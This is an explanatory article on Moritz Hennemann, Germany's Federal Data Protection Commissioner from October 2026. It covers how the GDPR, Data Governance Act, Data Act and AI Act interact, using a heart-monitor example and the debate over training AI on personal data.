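# Moritz Hennemann on the EU AI Act and the legal framework for artificial intelligence

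## Who Hennemann is and which laws he writes about

Moritz Hennemann is a German law professor who has headed Germany's federal data protection authority since 1 October 2026. His title is Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (*Bundesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, BfDI). His research covers data law, the rules on who may collect, use and share data. The European Union has written most of those rules in the past ten years, and in 2024 it added the AI Act, a regulation on artificial intelligence. AI systems learn from data, much of it about people, so a data protection commissioner has some authority over AI regardless of what the AI Act provides.

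His office is not the main German authority for the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, took on that role in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, a post on a consultancy's blog. The post argues that companies using AI will usually deal more with the data protection authorities than with the Bundesnetzagentur.

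### Career and election

Hennemann, who is 41, studied law in Heidelberg, Kraków and Oxford and took his doctorate in Freiburg in 2011 with a thesis on enforcing copyright on the internet. The University of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a year and a half as a corporate lawyer in Düsseldorf and a research stay at Harvard Law School. In 2019 he completed his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies a German academic for a chair. He held a chair for European and international information and data law in Passau from 2020 to 2023, then moved to Freiburg in October 2023. In November 2025 he also became a part-time judge at the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe. According to his chair's homepage at the University of Freiburg, the cases his division hears include claims arising from media publications.

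The commissioner's post fell vacant early because Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, herself a law professor and Hennemann's co-editor on his largest books, gave it up for health reasons after about two years. The conservative CDU/CSU proposed Hennemann, and its coalition partner, the Social Democrats (SPD), agreed. On 25 June 2026 the Bundestag elected him with 391 votes for, 122 against and 77 abstentions. He needed 316 votes, according to the verbatim record of the sitting, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). Dachwitz (2026) pointed out in *Neuer Bundesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit gewählt*, on the digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org, that there had been no public call for applications.

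Hennemann's term as Federal Commissioner is five years, and the University of Freiburg is holding his professorship open. The Commissioner's office is independent and has about 370 staff. It supervises federal public bodies and telecommunications companies, advises the Bundestag and deals with the public's right of access to official information, according to the university's *Prof. Dr Moritz Hennemann has been elected the new Federal Commissioner* (2026). For now, the data protection authorities of the German states supervise most private companies.

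### How the press placed him

Dachwitz described Hennemann as a representative of "business-oriented" data protection, who treats data as an economic good and stresses its use for innovation and business models. As evidence, Dachwitz noted that Hennemann had written a great deal on the EU's laws about using data and, in late 2025, had welcomed the European Commission's plans to simplify its digital rules. Dachwitz also found no expertise in freedom of information, the other half of the job.

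Other outlets were milder. In the left-leaning daily taz, the headline of Rath (2026), *Neuer Datenschutzbeauftragter*, labelled him "Mr. Moderat". The technology news site heise expected him largely to continue his predecessor's course, but its article *New Federal Data Protection Officer found* also recalled that in 2020 he had called the EU's main data protection law an "innovation barrier". It also reported his view that decisions on letting personal data flow to countries such as the United States should consider economic, industrial, security and defence policy as well as data protection. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry association, praised a practical and pragmatic approach like his predecessor's and hoped for an interpretation of data protection that favours innovation.

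Hennemann rejects the contrast between data protection and data use that the first of these labels implies. The coalition agreement had suggested adding "data use" to the commissioner's title, and in an interview published on 8 October, taz asked him whether he would now be a commissioner for data use. He answered that protection and use are two sides of the same coin, with data protection setting the guard rails (Rath (2026), *Datenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann*). Two days earlier, at his first press conference, he had promised supervision that would be "neither especially hard nor especially lax, but balanced". His ideal was data traffic that flows well but follows rules.

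He offered this comfortable formula in his first days in office, when he had no record of decisions to test it against. There is one early sign that he will not simply follow the coalition that chose him. The government wants to widen the powers of the intelligence services and take part of their supervision away from his office, and *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Hennemann repeated his predecessor's constitutional objections to the plan. We can infer little from this about how he would treat a company training a language model. His first statements on that subject, and on reforming data protection law generally, leaned towards the reformers.

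### The GDPR, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act

Four EU regulations make up the relevant legal framework. A regulation applies directly in every member state without needing a national law, but each country still has to decide which of its authorities will enforce it.

The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly anything one can do with personal data, including storing it. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whoever processes such data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The best known is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent as long as the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh those pursued. The company or authority must also stick to a stated purpose, use no more data than that purpose requires,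 and delete the data when it no longer needs them. People can ask to see their data, correct mistakes and, in many cases, demand deletion. Fines for the most serious breaches run up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 1 gives the regulation two aims, protecting people and keeping personal data moving freely within the EU, so the text gives some support to Hennemann's image of the coin.

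The Data Governance Act (DGA), in application since September 2023, is meant to make people and companies more willing to share data. Public bodies hold a lot of information that they cannot simply publish, because it contains trade secrets, other people's intellectual property or personal data. The DGA sets conditions for bodies that choose to release such information, for example that researchers work on it inside a secure environment, but does not force them to release it. It also regulates data intermediaries, businesses that connect those who have data with those who want it. They must notify an authority and stay neutral, meaning they may not exploit the data for their own purposes. The DGA also creates a register for organisations that collect data donated for the public good, such as for medical research, a practice the law calls "data altruism".

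The EU went from encouraging data access to requiring it with the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. A modern tractor records its fuel use, its engine's condition and the work it does in the field. Before the Act, the manufacturer usually controlled these data because it had built the machine and the connection. Now the farmer can demand them free of charge and can tell the manufacturer to pass them to someone else, such as an independent repair shop. The manufacturer needs a contract with the farmer before it may use the non-personal data. Other chapters protect companies against unfair data-sharing terms imposed by a stronger partner, let public bodies demand data in emergencies and make it easier to change cloud provider. The GDPR continues to apply to personal data.

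### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems as products, whether or not they handle personal data, and its duties grow with the risk of a given use. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Bitkom's *Praxisleitfaden KI & Datenschutz* (2024) gives the example of a warehouse, where a conventional program can update the stock list, while an AI system can use sales figures and the weather to forecast what customers will want next season.

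The Act bans practices at the top of the scale outright. Article 5 prohibits, among other things, social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, emotion recognition at work and in schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, added a ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban applies from 2 December 2026.

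High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated, and most of the Act's text is about them. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to education, law enforcement, migration and the courts. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants must run a risk management process, check the training data for gaps and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the system so that a human can oversee it and intervene. The employer who uses the software also has duties, including assigning competent people to oversee it. Annex III systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example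 because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but this exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that date, the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) describes the changes.

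Transparency duties address a different worry, that people may not realise they are dealing with AI. Under Article 50, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The article applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A high-risk system can also fall under these duties, so the usual picture of a pyramid with separate layers is slightly misleading.

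Everything else counts as minimal risk. The Act sets no special requirements for systems such as spam filters or the AI in video games, though their makers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. The GDPR still applies if personal data are involved.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, did not fit this scheme because they have no single use whose risk could be rated, so the Act gives them their own chapter. Their providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of those models must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents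 and secure the model against theft. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market got two extra years. The European Commission supervises this chapter itself and, since 2 August 2026, can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What he has published

Hennemann has followed the first three of these laws closely in his writing. The University of Freiburg's *Publications* (2026), which lists his works up to January of that year, opens with *Datenrecht*, a 342-page textbook on data law from 2025. In 2023 he and Specht-Riemenschneider edited a commentary on the DGA. Such commentaries explain a statute article by article. German lawyers rely heavily on them, and courts and authorities consult them when the statute's wording leaves a question open. The second edition, in 2025, added the Data Act and grew to 1,456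 pages. An English version of the DGA commentary appeared the same year, and an English commentary on the Data Act is in preparation.

His own chapters in these volumes show which provisions he has worked on most closely. On the DGA, he covers Articles 16 to 38, which begin with the rules on donated data. On the Data Act, he wrote with the lawyer Lothar Determann about Article 13, the provision against unfair terms, and Article 41, which concerns model contracts. On the GDPR, he has commented on Articles 12 to 14 in three editions since 2018, the first two with his Freiburg colleague Boris Paal. Those articles set out what an organisation must tell people about the use of their data. This work is fairly technical, and it suggests that he is interested in more than getting data to market.

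Hennemann has long written about AI, but as a side subject. In 2018 he published an article on artificial intelligence and competition law, which came out in English in 2020 in the collection *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A chapter of the same year, written with Lea Katharina Kumkar, covers automated financial advice ("robo-advice") and automated decisions about individuals. All of these appeared before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In 2024 he published a chapter on African data protection laws and AI, and in 2025 two chapters in a handbook on international economic law, which cover multilateral rules on digital trade and AI, and the place of AI in trade agreements.

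None of them is a commentary on the AI Act, and none of the books and articles listed as forthcoming or in preparation in January 2026 is about the Act either. The closest is an article on the Commission's simplification proposals, written with Yannick Gebehenne and Jan Siebler, but according to its subtitle it is about data law.

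## How the AI Act fits with the GDPR, the Data Act and the Data Governance Act

As of January 2026, Hennemann had published nothing specifically on the AI Act's risk-based design, but he did discuss AI in a 2025 interview with the daily Süddeutsche Zeitung, headlined "Data law: Europe's and Germany's homework" (in translation). According to the University of Freiburg, the interview was about the challenges of AI and the related data regulation. He seems to have approached AI there through data law, which fits his other work.

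Hennemann compares data law as a whole to a motorway network in a chapter for von Lewinski, Schröder and Barczak's *Datenrecht im Ausnahmefall* (2025), a volume on data law in emergencies. Contracts come first ("Contract is King!"), though the law increasingly requires their terms to be fair. Data protection is a traffic rule that all drivers must observe, and he notes that it often leads to stop signs or at least lower speeds. Other traffic rules cover sending data outside the EU. He does not list the AI Act among these rules, because the volume is mainly about how governments obtain data in a crisis, so the chapter does not show what he thinks of the Act's risk tiers.

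Hennemann thinks the Data Act and the Data Governance Act are meant to build markets, not only to repair markets that have failed. The Data Governance Act's rules for data intermediaries are an example. We can judge such a law by whether people start to exchange more data. The AI Act is closer to the safety rules for lifts and medical devices, and it works if accidents do not happen. Judging it by whether it makes data easier to use would miss most of its purpose.

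Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025 for *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. Most companies liked the AI Act's approach of matching duties to risk, but had trouble working out which risk class their own product belonged to. Several interviewees also doubted that fixed categories can work, because the harm a system does depends on where people use it. The study is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't reliably show how common they are, because it had few participants and the researchers chose them for their variety.

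### What Hennemann finds wrong with the data laws

Hennemann shares the aims of the data laws. In 2024 he and four co-authors welcomed the Data Act as a step in the right direction, and in the motorway chapter he approves of both voluntary sharing and compulsory access. But he complains that the EU kept adding laws without working out how they connect. The University of Freiburg's translation of the title of a 2024 article he wrote with Björn Steinrötter includes the phrase "old frictions".

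Hennemann and his co-authors found it deeply unsatisfactory that the Data Act leaves its relationship with the GDPR unresolved and in places makes it more complicated. They expected data protection limits to keep companies from handing over data. The gap between the Data Act and the DGA surprised them even more. The data intermediaries that the DGA regulates could help owners of connected products find buyers for their data, which the Data Act is meant to encourage. Yet the Data Act mentions intermediaries mostly in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, and offers no incentive to use them.

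Hennemann is similarly disappointed with donated data. In the motorway chapter, he reports that only two data altruism organisations had registered in the EU by October 2025. He blames weak incentives, above all that registered organisations get no relief from data protection rules.

Most of this was a forecast when he made it, since the Data Act did not yet apply. His most concrete evidence is the count of two organisations, which shows that uptake of the scheme has been low but not that data protection is the reason. Few people have heard of data altruism, and an organisation can collect donated data without registering, which could also explain the low uptake.

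### An example: a heart monitor and an arrhythmia detector

Suppose a company sells a wearable heart monitor that records electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity. A start-up wants recordings from thousands of wearers to train a model that detects arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. This example does not come from Hennemann.

The Data Act gives the start-up no right of its own to the recordings. Only the patient who owns the monitor, the "user" in the Act's terms, can start the transfer. The start-up therefore has to persuade patients one at a time, and it may have to pay the manufacturer reasonable compensation. Hennemann has drawn attention to this dependence on users and compares it to the GDPR's right to take one's data to another provider, which has a reputation for being little used.

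Even a willing patient can pass on only part of what the start-up needs. The right covers raw and pre-processed readings and the metadata needed to understand them, but not conclusions that the manufacturer's algorithms have drawn, such as a note that an episode looked like atrial fibrillation. A model usually learns from labelled examples, so the start-up would have to pay cardiologists to label the traces again. If the manufacturer is a small business, it generally has no duty to share the data. Apple or Alphabet could not get the data this way, because the Act excludes the largest platforms.

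The start-up also may not use the data to develop a product that competes with the monitor, which clearly rules out a rival monitor. An app that analyses recordings from the existing monitor is probably allowed, since the recitals name new services as one of the Act's aims. The wording does not make clear whether the ban also prevents the start-up from licensing its finished model to a rival manufacturer. In that case, the patients' data would have helped to improve a competing product, although the rival never received the data.

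Under the GDPR, electrocardiograms are health data, and Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent. The start-up also needs a legal basis under Article 6 for the training. When the manufacturer collects patients' data, it must tell them what it will do with the data. The start-up gets the data from someone else, so it must inform the patients separately, normally within a month, and tell them where the data came from.

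The DGA offers the start-up two alternatives to approaching patients one by one. An intermediary could collect the patients' requests and negotiate for all of them, and the Data Act's recitals mention pooling data for machine learning. The intermediary would have to stay neutral, so it could not train its own detector. Patients could also donate their recordings to a data altruism organisation, though they may have trouble finding one. Either way, the start-up must still comply with the GDPR, because the DGA provides no legal basis for processing personal data.

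The AI Act regulates the detector itself. Software that informs a diagnosis normally counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes the detector a high-risk AI system. Article 10 requires training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If most of the recordings come from men over sixty, the start-up has to add recordings from women and younger people, or restrict the detector to older men. Article 13 also requires it to give doctors instructions explaining how accurate the detector is and when it is likely to fail. The AI Omnibus delays these duties until August 2028, but the EU's separate law on medical devices already applies.

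### Which law prevails

If the Data Act or the Data Governance Act conflicts with data protection law, including the GDPR, data protection law prevails (Article 1(5) of the Data Act and Article 1(3) of the Data Governance Act). Article 2(7) of the AI Act, in its 2024 version, leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two special permissions to process personal data, one of them for detecting bias. No clause gives the AI Act or the Data Act priority over the other.

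If the patient owns the monitor, the Data Act's clause makes little difference, because patients also have a right to their own data under the GDPR. The clause matters more when a hospital buys the monitors, because the hospital is then the user and can demand data about its patients. IAPP's *EU Data Act operational impacts* explains that, under recital 7, the Data Act is not a legal basis for access by a user who is not the person concerned. The manufacturer must therefore find a basis in the GDPR before it hands over the data.

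Some lawyers thought the Data Act itself provided a legal basis for the transfer. The GDPR allows processing that a legal obligation requires, and the Data Act's duty to grant access looks like such an obligation. Specht-Riemenschneider, Hennemann's predecessor as Federal Commissioner, argued strongly for this reading while the Data Act was still a proposal. If it is right, the two laws do not conflict and the hospital gets its data. Otherwise, the GDPR blocks the transfer and the right of access is much less useful. Hennemann saw that the Data Act's effectiveness depends on this question, and he thought the final text had only partly settled it.

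For the hospital, the final text points to the stricter reading. Even the more generous reading would not be enough, because health data also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. The hospital will usually find one if it wants the recordings to treat its patients, but this will be much harder if it wants to pass them to the start-up for training.

The clause on which law prevails does not settle much, because it helps only once lawyers agree that there is a conflict, and they disagree about that. CMS, a law firm, calls the clause a "pseudo-solution" that creates legal uncertainty. Osborne Clarke, another firm, warns companies that they cannot rely on a general priority of the GDPR to avoid their access duties, and Taylor Wessing (2025) also denies that the GDPR always prevails. Law firms earn money from this kind of uncertainty, but the academics are no more confident. *The EU Data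 Act*, a scholarly volume of first assessments, largely leaves it to the EU's Court of Justice to reconcile the Data Act with other fields of law.

### Duplication and contradiction

In *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish between laws that contradict each other and laws that merely require similar work twice. They consider contradictions the worse problem, because companies may wait years for a court to resolve them. The position paper comes from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute on digitalisation, and the German Society for Law and Informatics.

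Their examples of duplication come mostly from the GDPR and the AI Act. Both laws require records, risk assessments, incident reports and IT security. The start-up with the arrhythmia detector would face all four pairs of duties, but the duties in some pairs differ more than they seem to. The GDPR's register of processing (Article 30) lists what a company does with personal data, while the AI Act's logs (Article 12) record what the detector did and when. A data protection impact assessment covers the risks to patients from the use of their data. The AI Act's risk management also has to address the risk that the detector misses an arrhythmia. The start-up could do much of this work together, but if the EU deleted one duty from each pair, some risks would go unchecked.

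Overlap with the rules for particular industries may be the bigger burden. The online bank N26 told Hacker and colleagues that, by its own rough estimate, the AI Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with what German banking supervisors already require. Doreen Soeder of the medical software company Tiplu said that device law already implicitly requires much of what the AI Act spells out, and wanted a single assessment in which the body that inspects medical devices would add the AI Act to its checklist. Article 43(3) of the AI Act largely provides for this. The Act also narrows incident reporting for medical devices, because device law has its own reporting system. Lawmakers therefore anticipated some of the duplication, but these provisions will help only if enough inspectors are qualified in time.

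Real contradictions are harder to find. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described a "compliance dilemma" over bias. To test whether the detector works equally well for all ethnic groups, the start-up has to know each patient's ethnic origin, and the GDPR gives that data the same special protection as health data. But Article 10(5) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, will not do, and requires them to delete it afterwards. The two laws therefore do not contradict each other for a high-risk system like this one, although the Alliance can fairly complain that small firms need clearer guidance on these conditions.

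Data minimisation is a similar case. The GDPR limits the start-up to the data it needs, and the AI Act requires a representative dataset. If the detector is meant to work for women as well as men, recordings from women are necessary, and the two requirements do not conflict. It is harder to settle how much data to collect, because engineers usually want more than they can prove they need and neither law specifies an amount.

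Definitions differ as well. BMW gave the example of biometric data, which must make it possible to identify someone uniquely under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. A processed heart recording might therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. This difference matters little for the start-up, because the recording is health data anyway.

The rules most likely to contradict each other are those on whether clinical testing or CE marking comes first. Under device law, a manufacturer must collect clinical evidence before its product can carry the CE mark, the sign that it meets EU requirements. According to Hacker and colleagues, the AI Act appears to imply that the mark comes first. If so, the start-up would need the mark to test its detector on patients, but would need the test to get the mark. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, and a court would probably look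 for a way around it, but a small company cannot plan a clinical trial around a ruling it can only guess at.

### Why there are several laws

In the same volume as Hennemann's motorway chapter, Specht-Riemenschneider and her adviser Ruben Schneider defend the variety of rules. They point out that users, manufacturers, third parties and the people whose data are at stake have different interests and need different protection. They also partly defend the GDPR's vague terms, because more precise ones would make it hard to keep the law up to date with new technology.

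The heart monitor example supports them. The patient has an interest in not being tied to one manufacturer, in keeping a heart condition private, in dealing with an honest go-between and in getting a correct diagnosis. Each of the four laws protects a different one of these interests. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a civil society group, made a related point to Hacker and colleagues, attributing the differences between the laws to democracy, in which many people negotiate many laws on different timetables.

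This is a good argument for having all four protections, but it does not justify poor coordination. Before buying the monitor, the patient should receive a notice under the Data Act about the data it produces. A second notice, under the GDPR, then explains what the manufacturer will do with the personal data. It is hard to see how the patient benefits from getting two. Specht-Riemenschneider and Schneider themselves list the "orchestration" of the digital laws among the lessons still to be learned in data protection and data economy law.

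Braun and colleagues take much the same position. They consider each law's aims legitimate and do not believe deregulation would solve the problem. Like Hennemann, they partly blame the priority given to data protection law without enough coordination with the newer laws. They list more causes than he does, including carelessness. For example, one article of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, refers to very large platforms in the English and French versions but to search in the German one. Hennemann's criticism centres on rules that slow down the use of data, so it carries over to the AI Act only in part. It applies well to the start-up's trouble in getting hold of recordings, but much less to whether the detector works.

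## Training AI on personal data

Hennemann hopes that reform will clear up the legal uncertainty about AI training. At his first press conference, on 6 October 2026, he gave this as an example of what he wants from the reform debate, according to a paraphrase in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*. In the headline of dpa-AFX's *Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2026), from the same day, he warns that AI also needs stop signs.

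The next day he told the Bundestag's digital committee that the law must define more clearly which data processing for AI training is wanted and which is not. According to beck-aktuell's *Neuer BfDI stellt Arbeitsagenda vor* (2026), he also called on lawmakers to be bolder and argued for graded duties. He said lighter rules could apply to activities that use little data, while stricter rules might apply where fundamental rights are especially at risk. In the interview taz published on 8 October, he told Rath that many modern services depend on analysing large amounts of data, including with AI.

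To see what is uncertain, suppose a man writes about his diabetes on a public web forum under his own name and mentions that his daughter has epilepsy. A company copies the forum, along with millions of other pages, to train a language model.

### Whether the model contains personal data

The forum post is personal data, so the GDPR applies as soon as the company copies it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on common interpretations, confirms this in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*.

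It is harder to say whether the finished model contains personal data too. Training turns text into billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look up the post in them. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued for reasons like this that a language model stores no personal data. But models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it, especially text that appears many times. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised German song lyrics, although that was a copyright case.

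The EDPB took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which the Irish authority had requested. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract data about people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities must check this case by case, and developers must document why their models meet this standard.

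If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the man has no right to have anything removed from it. If it is not, every company that runs the model may be processing his data and needs its own legal basis. The Opinion adds that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the developer broke the law in training but the model is anonymous, the breach does not make later use of the model unlawful, though the authority can still punish the developer.

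### The three-part test

The company cannot realistically ask everyone in the forum for consent, so it will probably rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, set three conditions, all of which the company must meet. It should document its assessment before it starts.

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and present rather than speculative. Building a chatbot that helps users would normally qualify. Collecting text in case it proves useful would not.
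2. The processing must be necessary. If the company could reach its goal just as effectively with less intrusive means, such as synthetic data or a smaller selection of websites, it has to use them.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This depends on the effect on them, on what they could reasonably expect, and on any safeguards.

The third condition causes most of the uncertainty. The man expected other people with diabetes to read his post, but if he wrote it in 2012, he could hardly have expected a language model to learn from it. The purpose of the system matters too. *RGPD et IA* (Fernandez, 2026), a post on a web agency's blog, contrasts an internal tool that sorts customer requests with a system that scrapes public profiles to assess job applicants, which would be much harder to justify. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that AI training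 can pass the test, but it does not approve any particular model.

The Cologne Higher Regional Court applied the test to Meta in May 2025. The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia had sought an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, and the court refused it. The court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose, that training requires large amounts of data that can't be reliably and completely anonymised, and that Meta's interest prevailed. Its reasons included that Meta used only public posts, removed identifiers such as names and email addresses, and had told users about its plans. Users could also object or set their posts to private.

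The ruling is a weaker precedent than it may seem. The court examined the case only provisionally, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet decided the question. Meta was also unusually well placed because it could reach most of the people concerned through its own apps, whereas a company that scrapes a forum has no such contact with the people who wrote there.

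### Sensitive data

Information about diabetes and epilepsy is health data, so the company must also find an exception to the ban in Article 9. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in another case about Meta, that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive items, the ban covers the entire dataset even if only one item is sensitive. A strict reading of this ruling would make almost any large scrape of the web illegal.

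One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It probably covers the man's diabetes but not his daughter's epilepsy, since she published nothing. Opinion 28/2024 does not analyse Article 9, but the Cologne court held that, for data about third parties, the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. It took this idea from the Court of Justice's case law on search engines, which also could not operate if they had to check every page in advance.

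The comparison is imperfect because a search engine can delete a link within minutes, whereas a developer may be unable to remove a fact from a trained model. The daughter is also unlikely to know that her illness is in the training data, so a ban that depends on her request will rarely protect her.

### Objecting and having data erased

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, the man can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, but he has to give reasons relating to his own situation. The company may continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh his. If his objection succeeds, he can demand that the company erase his data under Article 17.

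The company can delete the post before training. Afterwards, the only certain way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for one person. Developers therefore tend to filter the model's outputs, which hides the information from users but leaves it in the model. Opinion 28/2024 suggests that developers offer an unconditional opt-out from the start and leave some time between collecting the data and using them. Both measures help prevent the problem, as long as people know about the training.

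Under the EDPB's draft on scraping, a company may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That is sensible for a scraper that has no addresses, but it means people often won't know they have a reason to use their right to object. The draft partly makes up for this by advising companies to limit what they collect, for example by considering leaving out sites that structurally contain certain types of data and sites that clearly oppose scraping. A health forum would be an example of the first kind.

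### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Data Omnibus, which would add rules on AI training to the GDPR. Under a new Article 88c, companies could rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing and operating AI, subject to the balancing test, safeguards and an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite efforts to keep them out.

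The Council, which represents the member states, first rejected the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that the Council explicitly opposed it. But by September a leaked text from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, included the idea, numbered 88bis, and on 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

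KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new text lets companies process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system or model, still subject to the balancing test. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This covers more cases than the Commission's version, but the right to object may be weaker, because Article 21 normally requires people to give reasons.

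The exception covers sensitive data only if they are in the training set incidentally. A company that finds such data has to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. For a company that scrapes the whole web, the forum post would probably be incidental. A company that scrapes diabetes forums to build a medical chatbot is collecting health data on purpose, so it could not use the exception. The start-up with the arrhythmia detector could not use it either, because it needs heart recordings. The exception therefore mainly helps developers of general-purpose models.

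The Council also wants a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A developer could then buy the forum's posts with the names replaced and argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. This argument is risky for free text, since a post that mentions a town, a job and a daughter with epilepsy may identify its author even without a name.

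None of this is law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which negotiations between the institutions can begin. In early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. According to KIberblick, the German government's main complaint was weak protection of trade secrets, so its vote is little evidence of its view on AI training.

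### The dispute over the article

The best argument for the article is that a statute can provide certainty that guidance cannot. The EDPB's opinions and guidelines do not bind courts, so a developer that follows them may still lose in Cologne, Dublin or Luxembourg. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council's June draft on similar grounds, for moving much of the reform into guidance and explanatory recitals. Meta can afford years of litigation, but a small European developer may decide not to train a model. And if the law required consent, nobody could lawfully train on the open web, because developers cannot ask people they cannot reach.

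vzbv's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2025), the response of Germany's federation of consumer organisations to the Commission's original text, calls the AI rules disproportionate privileging. The GDPR generally applies the same rules to every technology. Under the proposal, a company that analysed the forum posts with ordinary statistics would get neither the special article nor the exception for sensitive data, although AI training may well be the more intrusive use. The federation also expects the largest technology companies, most of them from outside Europe, to benefit most, since they have the lawyers to exploit vague terms.

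The federation would still allow training without consent, but proposes a separate legal basis for it with strict conditions. Developers would have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, inform people about specific risks beforehand, and protect against the model reproducing data or identifying people. The right to object would extend to people without an account, such as the daughter, and children's data would require consent. It also wants to delete the exception for sensitive data.

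Other critics go further. noyb, the organisation of the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, describes the Council's text as "digital expropriation" in its statement *AI* (2026). In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems warns that AI companies will be free to use everything people have ever entered into digital systems. The European teachers' union body ETUCE objects in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that large companies could exploit the data of students and educators.

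Schrems overstates what the text provides, because a company would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. Supporters overstate it too, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for training, and the new article would leave the balancing, the hardest part, as unsettled as before. The exception for sensitive data would change more. It would replace the Cologne court's improvised solution with a written rule and require the developer that finds the data to act, so the daughter would not have to ask first.

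### Wendehorst's draft

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, presented a draft for a separate EU regulation on data protection in AI at the end of 2024. One of its main proposals is an extensive exemption from the GDPR for non-commercial activities, small and medium-sized companies and low-risk processing. Germany's governing parties adopted this proposal in their coalition agreement and want to implement it at EU level, according to the University of Vienna's *German Coalition Agreement* (2025).

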